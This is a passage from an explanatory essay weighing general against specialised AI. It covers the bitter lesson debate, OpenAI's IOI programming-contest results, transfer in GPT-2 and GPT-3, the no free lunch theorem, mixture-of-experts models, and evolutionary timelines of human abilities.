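The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. His *A Better Lesson* argues that learning systems had moved human design rather than removing it. His main example is the convolutional neural network, then the standard kind of network for recognising images. Its designers built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thought a network would need vastly more computation to learn this for itself. People also design the training procedure, collect the images and label them. He described a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed-limit sign, which people don't do because they know stop signs are red. In his view, collecting enough labelled images to teach the network about colour would put human knowledge into the system just as programming it in would.

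Brooks also questioned the supply of cheap computation. He cited reports that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty. In the made-up example above, the hand-written knowledge would stay ahead for 66 years instead of seven if the doubling time were twenty years. Developers have so far got around this by buying many more chips, which keeps total computation growing but does not make it cheap. Brooks concluded that people should compare the total cost of each approach, including the human ingenuity it needs.

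Brooks is right that the human work doesn't disappear, but some of it can be reused. XCON's rule about panel space was useful for one company's computers, while the principle that an object's position in the picture doesn't matter is useful for cats, tumours and number plates, so network designers had to work it out only once. Labels are more like XCON's rules, since somebody who has labelled a million road signs must start again for tumours. Brooks's objection therefore applies more strongly to labelled data than to network design, and it still has some force now that AI companies pay experts to write training tasks.

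Later work on images partly supported both of them. In 2020 researchers at Google trained a network without convolutions that matched or beat the best convolutional networks. So a network could largely learn even the design principle that Brooks had picked as indispensable, but it needed about 300 million labelled images to do so.

### Do language models fit the lesson?

Language models avoid much of the labelling because the answers are already in the text, but people wrote that text. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton in 2025 whether language models were an example of his lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation and keep improving with more of it until the text on the internet runs out, but that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another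 example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

Part of Sutton's reason is close to the problem with lists of tasks. He said the world is so big that nobody can teach a system everything beforehand, including the habits of the people it will work with, so it has to learn these on the job.

Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for this kind of learning. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and more scalable methods then outperform theirs. He also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

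Some of the best evidence for Patel's suggestion comes from models that first learn from human text and then improve by trial and error. OpenAI has published an unusually direct comparison of this kind of training with a strategy written by hand.

### A programming contest

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems worth 600 points in total, with points awarded separately for each problem's subtasks. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how two of the company's models did on these problems. Both were developed from o1, a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

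For the contest, OpenAI built a specialised version called o1-ioi. Engineers continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. They also designed a test-time strategy, meaning a procedure for getting answers out of the finished model and choosing among them:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on them, and put programs with identical outputs into the same group.
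3. Score the programs with a learned scoring function and take off points for failed tests. The engineers tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest and favouring the best-scoring groups.

The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no hand-written strategy. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

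| System and way of choosing programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, programs with the most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-designed strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, raising it to the 49th percentile. The third row shows that o1-ioi could often write a good program, but the strategy often failed to select it. o3 passed the gold threshold under the 50-submission limit, and it wrote about a tenth as many programs for each problem as o1-ioi wrote for a single subtask.

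OpenAI found that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. On problems where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared its outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit. Engineers had built this comparison into o1-ioi's strategy by hand, whereas o3 learned to use it during training because it led to more correct answers.

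The o1-ioi system competed live, with ten hours for the six problems, while OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems after the contest. The contest took place after o3's training data cut-off, and a search found no sign of the problems in the data, so o3 probably hadn't memorised the answers.

A larger problem is that o3 differed from o1-ioi in much more than the missing strategy. OpenAI had trained it further, and it was a better programmer. The hand-designed strategy might have raised o3's score too, but OpenAI gives no result for that combination. The experiment shows that, within months, more training can make up for the loss of a hand-written strategy, but not that the strategy had become useless.

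There is also evidence that such strategies still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) gave a similar procedure to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The procedure generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. With this help, the model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. A hand-written strategy can be well worth having for someone who can't train a better model, as XCON's rules were for Digital.

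### Domain knowledge and domain focus

The contest is weak evidence on whether general training beats training on programming, because both models had been trained on programming. OpenAI hasn't published how much of o3's training was on programming.

The comparison does let us distinguish two ways of specialising. Domain knowledge here means what people write into a system about a field, such as a rule about panel space or a procedure for choosing contest programs. Domain focus means training a system mainly on one field and letting it work out the rules. The o1-ioi system had both, and OpenAI measured them separately on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their contest results. The extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and adding the full hand-designed strategy raised it to 2,214, a gain about three times as large. Later, o3 scored 2,724 without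 the strategy, but nobody has shown that it could have done so without training on programming.

Knowledge written in by hand can therefore lose its value even when training on the same field remains valuable. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* for specialised systems that learn their speciality. Their reason is instead that resources are limited, and a system that spends them on fewer tasks can usually do those tasks better.

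The bitter lesson is a strong argument against Cyc, even though Cyc was meant to be general, but a much weaker one against narrow systems that learn. A firm that trains a model only on invoices is following Sutton's advice if it uses a standard learning algorithm and as much data as it can get.

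## Why might one learned system handle tasks it was never built for?

Nobody built Gemini 1.5 Pro or Mistral-small to read Spanish electricity bills, but both did it when prompted. The third premise in the case for general systems is that skills transfer like this, from the tasks a system was trained on to other tasks. Language models are the main evidence for this premise. Their range is surprising at first because their basic training consists only of predicting text.

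### How predicting text can teach a task

A language model such as GPT-2 reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text *x* with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

p(*x*) = p(*s*₁) × p(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × p(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the weights so that real text gets a higher probability.

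In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained why learning to predict text might teach a model more than grammar. Web pages contain many tasks that people have done in passing. On one page in GPT-2's training data, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French "parfum". To give "parfum" a high probability at that point, a model needs weights that capture something about how English words correspond to French ones. A model that gets better at predicting such pages also gets better at translating, even though nobody marked them as translation exercises.

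A model could in theory predict its training text by storing it, but GPT-2 was too small to do this. Its 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 GB at four bytes each, and the text took up 40 GB. The same weights therefore had to help predict many passages. A change to the weights that helps with addition wherever it occurs, in receipts, recipes and school exercises, would improve predictions on thousands of passages, while a change that helps only with the total on a single receipt would improve them on one. Training therefore tends to use the limited space for structure that many tasks share.

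*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, offers an analogy. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the route to each shop she uses, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can also drive to places she has never visited. According to the same page, though, no mature formal theory yet describes what makes one mind more general than another.

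The prompt selects the task. A system with only one job estimates p(output | input). A general system may have to do different things with the same input, such as translating a news story or summarising it, so Radford and colleagues described its job as estimating p(output | input, task). A language model receives the task as text, along with the input. If a prompt contains an English sentence and a request to translate it into French, French words are the likely continuation, because they usually follow such requests on web pages.

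In principle, a model can learn a task such as translation by predicting text, without a special training objective. The correct answer to a translation exercise is also the correct prediction of the next words, so a perfect predictor of correctly answered exercises would translate perfectly. Real models are not perfect predictors, and Radford and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting text than from labelled answers.

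### Why OpenAI moved away from task-by-task data

In 2019 the usual way to make a language system broader was to train it on several labelled data sets at once. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 combinations of a data set and a training objective. Radford and colleagues thought this would never be enough, because each combination counts as only one training example for a system meant to generalise to new tasks, and learning systems typically need hundreds to thousands of examples. People would have to create hundreds or thousands of labelled data sets, and the researchers doubted that anyone could keep this up. This is the first premise again, from the labellers' point of view.

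OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents without choosing any tasks in advance, then tested it without fine-tuning. On a set of questions about short passages, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 89 for humans. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-2 relied on shortcuts, such as answering "who" questions with any name in the passage.

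GPT-2 was worse at summarizing news articles. Its score rose by 6.4 points when the article was followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, so a few characters of prompt did change the task. But the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked from the article at random.

Translation gives the clearest sign of transfer. GPT-2's training data contained only about 10 MB of French, left in by accident when the researchers tried to remove all non-English pages. That is roughly a 500th of what earlier translation research used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, when translating French into English, but only 5 in the other direction. It had learned to write good English from 40 GB of other text, and that skill evidently carried over. It still wasn't a good translator, since the best system trained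 without paired translations scored 33.5.

A year later OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. One reason to avoid fine-tuning was the cost of collecting examples. Another was that a large model trained on a narrow data set can exploit accidental patterns in it. If every fraudulent invoice in a training set happens to have a round total, a fine-tuned model may learn to treat round totals as a sign of fraud. It will then score well on test invoices from the same source but badly on invoices from other sources.

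OpenAI's researchers relied on few-shot prompts, usually with 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. They tested this approach with word puzzles they thought unlikely to appear on the web. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to recover the word.

| Examples in the prompt | Inserted symbols removed correctly | Reversed words restored correctly |
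|---|---|---|
| None | 8.26% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 45.4% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 0.44% |

In the first puzzle, a model picked up an unfamiliar task with no training on it. The second puzzle asked GPT-3 to turn "stcejbo" back into "objects". That task is just as easy to explain to a person, but a hundred examples made almost no difference to the model's performance.

### Did GPT-3 learn the task or recognise it?

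A prompt might teach a model something new or only call up something from its training data. OpenAI's researchers said they could not tell which GPT-3 was doing, and that it probably varied by task. Translation must come from pretraining, while removing symbols from words looks more like a new skill. Many tasks fall in between, such as a familiar kind of exercise in an unfamiliar format.

The arithmetic tests in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" show why it is hard to tell how general a learned skill is. The paper reports a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, which found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. With examples in the prompt, it got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. If it made errors independently on each digit, that would mean about 93% accuracy per digit and about 69% on five-digit sums, but it got only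 about 10% of those right. GPT-3 had evidently learned something broader than a list of answers but narrower than the method children learn at school. Later models are much better at sums like these, but the same uncertainty applies to harder tasks.

In work presented in 2025, Laura Ruis of University College London and her colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced particular answers from two of the company Cohere's language models. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. For the mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many answers to one type of problem, and they often showed the method in formulas or computer code. This is good evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the mathematical answers, but it is also evidence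 that they had seen the type of problem before.

In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch on invented letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models solved new puzzles of familiar types almost perfectly, but nearly always failed when a puzzle required transformations outside their training. A little fine-tuning on the new type largely fixed this. Small models trained on such narrow data may be a poor guide to models trained on much of the web, but nobody can be as sure what the larger models' training data lacks.

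Current models probably owe their breadth both to learning methods that carry over to new cases and to training that covers so much that few everyday tasks are entirely unfamiliar. Which of these explains a model's success hardly matters to a company that needs invoices processed, but it does matter for tasks that do not exist yet, because no training data can contain them. A model should be able to do a new task made of familiar parts, but it may fail at one that needs an unfamiliar method.

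### The no free lunch theorem

An old result in learning theory appears to rule out general-purpose learning altogether. David Wolpert published it in the 1990s, and researchers call it the no free lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data. In symbols, for any two algorithms *A* and *B*,

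Σ E(error | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(error | *f*, *m*, *B*)

The sum runs over every possible problem *f*, *m* is the number of training examples, and E(error) is the expected share of mistakes on unseen cases.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows why this is true with an example about bowls of oatmeal, adapted here to invoices. Suppose an invoice has three yes-or-no features: whether the supplier is new, whether the total is above $1,000 and whether the bank details have changed. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of invoice. Suppose also that each kind is either always honest or always fraudulent. A problem is then a list of eight labels, one for each kind, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists.

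An algorithm is given the correct labels for seven kinds and has to predict the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 lists fit any seven labels, one in which the eighth kind is honest and one in which it is fraudulent. The algorithm has the same data in both cases, so it makes the same prediction and is right in one. The 256 lists form 128 such pairs, so every algorithm is right on 128 lists, or half. This includes an algorithm that looks for patterns, one that predicts the opposite of every pattern, and one that always answers "honest".

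Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who run the same tests of several learning methods on data held back from training. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

The theorem seems to favour specialists. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates it by plotting each classifier's performance as a curve over all possible distributions of data. The area under every curve is the same, so a classifier can do better on some distributions only by doing worse on others, and a general-purpose classifier is mediocre on all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues, in their February 2026 case for specialisation, conclude from the theorem that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem and that no system can be good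 at literally everything.

They are right if "everything" means every possible task. But the theorem gives no more support to an invoice specialist than to a general model. A specialist trained on last year's invoices also has to predict unseen cases, and it is right half the time when averaged over all 256 lists. It works in practice only because new invoices resemble old ones in some regular way. Defending the specialist therefore already assumes that the world has regularities, and the remaining dispute is over how many different tasks share them.

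### Real problems have patterns

Chollet's 2019 paper gives the standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but the problems that arise in our universe are nothing like an even sample of these, because its physical laws make it a specialised environment. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more strongly that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the past contains no information about the future. The theorem therefore assumes that learning is impossible, which is why all learning algorithms are equally good under it.

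In the invoice example, suppose that whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on at most one of the three features. Only eight of the 256 lists are then possible: all honest, all fraudulent, and two for each feature. Any two of these eight differ on at least four kinds of invoice, so seven labels are enough to identify the right list. An algorithm that looks for such a rule will therefore always predict the eighth label correctly. By the theorem, it is still right on only 128 of the 256 lists, so it is right on 120 of the other 248, or 48.4%. If real fraud nearly always follows one of these simple rules, the drop from 50% to 48.4% on the other lists matters very little.

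Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, made this idea of simplicity exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Random data almost never have a short program. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits. Real data can often be compressed much more, and the researchers showed this by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of many image collections and tables, often to far below their original size.

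A simple world helps only if the algorithm prefers the same kind of simplicity. Wolpert makes this point with a formula in which an algorithm's average performance is the sum, over all problems, of how often each problem arises multiplied by how well the algorithm does on it. So showing that some problems arise more often than others doesn't show which algorithm to use.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested the networks too. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images. They then trained convolutional networks, which engineers designed for photographs, on these images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still generalised well. The researchers also found that GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complicated ones, and that language models with random weights favoured simple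 sequences before any training.

They link simplicity to generalisation with a bound on the error that a trained model will make on new cases:

true error ≤ training error + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*]

Here *K* is essentially the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule the model has learned, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than it did in training. For a rule of 100,000 bits, the bound is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise well if what it has learned is simple.

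This explains why one kind of learning algorithm works on so many problems, but it does not show that one trained system can handle them all. Goldblum and colleagues trained on each table separately, so they found that the method was general, which is also what Toby Ord said of MuZero. Flight delays and advertising clicks may both follow simple rules, yet a model of one may not help predict the other. Transfer requires tasks to have some content in common, as translating from French and writing English do. The reply to the no free lunch theorem removes an objection to general systems, but evidence for transfer has to come from experiments like those on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

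A weaker version of the theorem also holds, in which any fixed learning algorithm fails on some problem where another succeeds. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could avoid this limit by choosing among many algorithms, but the procedure for choosing is itself an algorithm, as Wolpert's two scientists illustrate, so the theorem applies to it too. At best, a general system can be good at the problems people are likely to have.

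### Legg and Hutter's measure

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to write this kind of assumption into a definition of intelligence in 2007. They score an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, which means every world or game that a computer program could simulate and that gives a bounded total reward. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more, and one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.

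Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as a goal for AI because no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. That rules out a perfect score but not obviously a high one, because the weights fall so quickly that an agent could ignore all but a finite number of environments and lose very little. The more serious difficulty is that an environment with a short description can still be hard, since a few lines of code can define a cipher that no existing computer could break.

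The measure is also a poor guide to useful work because it gives more weight to tasks with shorter descriptions. The rules of noughts and crosses fit into a short program, while a program that simulated a company's suppliers, their tax rules and their mistakes would be enormous, so noughts and crosses would count for vastly more than checking invoices. The exact weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, and Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general. Legg and Hutter's formula does show that "good at many things" can be defined precisely without counting every conceivable problem equally. To guide the choice between narrow and general AI, the weights would have to reflect what people need, which nobody has measured.

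### Finite resources and negative transfer

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each one approaches zero. This argument doesn't depend on the no free lunch theorem. They compare such a system to a generalist species, which evolves traits that suit several environments but never the best combination for any one of them.

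The finite-resource argument works if each task needs its own share of the energy, but it is much weaker if learning one task also teaches part of another. Suppose that learning to read invoices takes 100 units of training, of which 90 go on language, tables and numbers, and only 10 on invoices themselves. Suppose also that 19 other document tasks need the same 90 units, plus 10 of their own. Twenty separate systems would take 2,000 units, while one system that learned the common part once would take 90 + 20 × 10 = 290. If only 10 of each task's 100 units were common, the single system would take 1,810 and the saving would be small. The argument therefore depends on how much the tasks share, which is the question it was meant to settle.

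Specialists can benefit from the common part as well. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's general model can spend its whole budget on adapting it to invoices. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend that systems gain generic knowledge from unlabelled data, then adapt quickly to the tasks that matter. They share the third premise but disagree about what a finished system should look like.

Transfer can also be negative, because two tasks sometimes need different values for the same weights. For example, 03/04/2026 means 4 March on an American invoice and 3 April on a British one. If a model can't tell where an invoice comes from, each American example pushes its weights towards one reading and each British example pushes them back. The model then does worse in both countries than two separate models would. If it can use the supplier's address, it can learn both rules and when each applies.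 This is why it helps to estimate p(output | input, task) instead of p(output | input).

Tasks can also compete for a model's capacity. In 2019, researchers at Facebook trained models on up to 100 languages. With model size fixed, adding languages at first helped those with little text, because they benefited from related languages. As the number grew, accuracy fell overall. Making the model larger recovered part of the loss. So learning one task can help or hurt another in the same system, depending partly on how much capacity each task has. Developers can add capacity, but a larger model costs more to run, even for a customer who needs only one language.

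Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist. That seems likely, since the two tasks have almost nothing in common. The prediction is less safe for a system that handles both invoices and contracts, which are more alike. Only testing general systems against specialists can show when the specialist does better.

### Models that route inputs to different weights

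Many large language models now reduce this competition with a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. Only the highest-scoring experts process that token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. Training adjusts the router and the experts at the same time.

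Mixtral, a model Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two of them for each token, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights are active at once. It therefore has many more weights for learning different tasks than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation, and it can send tokens that need conflicting processing to different experts.

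Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as evidence for their position, arguing that they look general but perform best through internal specialisation. This is correct in the sense that different inputs use different weights, and the design's success suggests that making every weight serve every input is wasteful.

Mixtral's experts are less specialized than their name suggests. When Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled text from different fields, they found no clear division by subject. Papers on biology and philosophy, for example, went to much the same experts. The clearer patterns concerned the form of the text, such as the spaces that indent lines of code. An expert also can't work alone, because it depends on the layers before it and on attention layers that all inputs share, which combine information from different tokens.

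Routing is therefore a form of specialisation within a model's weights, but it doesn't turn the model into a collection of narrow systems. Nobody has to list the tasks in advance, decide which expert should do each one or collect separate data for it. A new kind of invoice goes through the same router as everything else. A developer would have a collection of narrow systems if they trained separate models on invoices, contracts and tax forms, then added a program to send each document to the right one. That program would need a rule for documents that fit none of the three.

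## What does the short history of human abilities show?

The fourth premise in the case for general systems is that people do modern work with abilities that evolved before the work existed. If so, humans are an example of transfer. The evidence consists mostly of dates for when the abilities evolved and when the work began.

### From early animals to programming

| Event | Approximate time ago | Human generations since |
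|---|---|---|
| First animals | 600 million years or more | – |
| First vertebrates | 520 million years | – |
| First mammals | 225 million years | – |
| First apes | 25 million years | – |
| Human and chimpanzee lines separate | 6–7 million years | 200,000–280,000 |
| Rapid brain growth begins | 2.5 million years | 83,000–100,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 10,000–12,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 years | 400–480 |
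| Writing | 5,300 years | 180–210 |
| Programming of electronic computers | 80 years | about 3 |

The counts assume 25 to 30 years per generation, so 12,000 years of farming is 400 to 480 generations. Counts that span millions of years are rougher, because early members of the human line may have had children younger.

The large human brain evolved late. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that brain size barely changed when upright posture appeared four to six million years ago, and that a fourfold expansion of the brain began 2.5 million years ago. Many other abilities are far older. Bennett (2023), in *A brief history of intelligence*, lists five breakthroughs: steering in the first animals with a left and a right side, trial-and-error learning in early vertebrates, mental simulation in early mammals, modelling of minds in early primates, and language in early humans.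 Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* describes five different steps, which Andrew Barron and two colleagues based on how brains compute, so the number of steps depends on how one classifies brains.

People draw at least three conclusions from these dates. One is that modern work is too recent to have shaped the brain, so people must do it with abilities that evolved for other tasks. Another is that the step from apes to humans was short, so whatever it added may be simple. Some roboticists conclude that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, because they took most of evolutionary time to develop. All three could be true, but they support different kinds of engineering.

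### Modern work is too recent to have shaped the brain

Ngo used this argument in 2020 to support what he called the generalisation-based approach. Natural selection shaped human brains for the lives of our ancestors, and people now use those brains to do science and run companies.

People have been programming for too few generations for natural selection to have made them much better at it. Suppose that 1% of people carry a gene variant that makes them better programmers, and that carriers have 3% more surviving children, which is a strong advantage. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 3% each generation, so after three generations carriers make up 1.09% of the population. Even that overstates the change, because hardly anyone programmed in the first of those generations. People who write software must therefore rely on older abilities and a good deal of learning. An engineer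 who finds this persuasive would train one system broadly and expect it to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published on 25 November 2025, Patel asked him why models need so much more data than people. Sutskever first considered what people inherit, and he thinks there is a strong case that evolution supplied a lot of our ability to see, hear and move. He says he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although small children are mostly at home and see little variety. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on eyesight that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

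Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped people learn them. Sutskever infers that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the likely reason is a better way of learning rather than a complicated stock of inherited knowledge. On this view, engineers should look for that way of learning. The resulting system might know much less than today's models when it is first released. He compares it to a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He declined to describe the principle he has in mind and acknowledged that it may be hard to copy if neurons do more computation than people think.

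Programming is too recent for people to have evolved circuits for it, but that doesn't mean a better learning method is the only other explanation for their ability. A student who takes up programming already has language, a sense of number, and long practice at working out why something went wrong. Inherited knowledge about objects and causes could also help, even though it didn't evolve for software. Sutskever himself gives emotions as an example of something old and inherited that helps in new situations. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions, most of which evolved in our mammal ancestors, give people a rough sense of whether they are doing well, and still work in the modern world because they are simple.

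People also shaped modern tasks to fit their own abilities. The first programmers entered numerical codes, but by the late 1950s they had replaced most of these with languages that look like algebra or English. A programming language that nobody can learn doesn't survive, and nobody earns a living by multiplying 20-digit numbers in their head. The jobs that exist are therefore a biased sample of possible tasks, and human success at them exaggerates how general human abilities are.

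### Selection since farming began

Four hundred generations is long enough for some evolution. With the same 3% advantage, a variant would spread from 1% to 99% of the population in about 311 generations, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 years. John Hawks and his colleagues argued in 2007 that human adaptation had recently sped up, and researchers have since been able to track the spread of variants using DNA from ancient skeletons.

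In a 2024 study, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues at Harvard compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people. They looked for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction, which chance and migration alone would rarely produce. They found 347 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. The variant for blood type B rose from almost nothing to about 8% in 6,000 years. Many variants that affect the same trait also moved together. A combined genetic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years.

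The same study found a rise in combinations of variants that today predict higher intelligence-test scores and more years of schooling. This rise is hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, these traits can only be measured in modern industrial societies, so nobody knows what the variants did for a Bronze Age farmer. The study also covers only one part of the world.

These results are evidence against the common claim that the human mind is exactly as it was before farming, but they weaken the argument about recent work much less. Selection mostly made existing variants more or less common, and a new mental ability would probably need many new variants that work together. Writing is about 200 generations old, but only about one adult in eight could read in 1820, so for most of that time selection for good readers could have affected few families. Programming is too recent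 for selection to have had a meaningful effect.

### The step from apes to humans was short

The human and chimpanzee lines have been separate for only about 1% of the time since the first animals appeared. Chimpanzees don't do physics, so something important changed in that 1%. But there was little time to evolve separate mechanisms for physics, law and music, so one modest change may have been enough, such as a larger brain of much the same design. On this view, engineers should take a general design that works fairly well and make it bigger, or look for one missing ingredient.

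In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with a founding member of OpenAI, Patel relays a suggestion from the writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman that a scalable brain design arose in birds as well as in primates. A bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly, however, while human ancestors had hands that made extra learning more useful. In the human line, the benefit of a bigger brain may therefore have changed more than the brain's design.

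Richard Ngo argues in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that evolution did not favour skill at technology in chimpanzees, because they had no accumulating culture in which that skill would have helped them. If so, their lack of technology is poor evidence that the ability was hard to evolve.

Even a short period may have been enough for a complicated change. David MacKay, a British physicist, calculated how much information natural selection can add to a genome under a simple model of fitness. Without sexual reproduction, the limit is about one bit per generation, or about 31 kilobytes over 250,000 generations. With sexual reproduction, the limit rises to roughly the square root of the number of useful bits in the genome. For a genome with 100 million useful bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation, which would in principle be enough to rewrite all the useful bits 25 times in 250,000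 generations. Real selection is far less efficient, but the calculation does not rule out a complicated change.

A late step may also depend on long preparation, as a railway's first one-hour trip depends on ten years of construction. The economist Robin Hanson makes this kind of argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he suggests that the brain is general because it contains a very large set of evolved tools that can combine in many ways. He accepts that some key event early in human history sped up the growth of human abilities without changing the brain's structure much. But he thinks this may have happened because humans had finally accumulated enough good tools to copy each other's behaviour reliably. Someone who wanted to build such a brain would need to collect a great many tools rather than find one missing ingredient.

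Hanson's account and the brain-size account are both speculative, and the same dates fit both. The short step from chimpanzee to human is reasonable evidence that few changes were needed, but AI engineers don't have a chimpanzee brain to start from.

### Perception and movement took the longest

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks used the timeline to argue that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense its surroundings and move about in them. He pointed out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and that fish and insects took some three billion years more. Apes, humans, farming, writing and expert knowledge then followed at an increasing pace.

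He was criticising researchers who wrote programs to reason about descriptions of the world that people had prepared. He thought this left out the hard part. He recommended first building simple but complete creatures, at about the level of insects, and then adding abilities in layers. The bottom layer of one of his robots kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors and worked without a central model of the world.

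In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because the brain's machinery for seeing and moving evolved over an immensely long time. Abstract thought is a recent trick that people aren't yet very good at, and it seems hard only because we notice the effort.

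Moravec's paradox has been a fairly good forecast. OpenAI's o3 passed the gold-medal threshold on a programming contest, while in late 2025 Sutskever still thought robots were far from learning new physical skills in the real world as quickly as people do. Brooks's stronger claim, that reasoning becomes simple once a system can sense and act, has been less accurate. Language models learned to translate, program and solve mathematical problems without first being able to walk or see, so engineers did not have to follow the order in which these abilities evolved.

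The supply of data may also explain the paradox. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think, but almost nothing about which muscles they tighten to pick up a cup. A model can therefore learn programming from the web, but not how to handle a cup. If this explanation is right, robots could improve quickly once someone collects enough recordings of movement, even though physical skill took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

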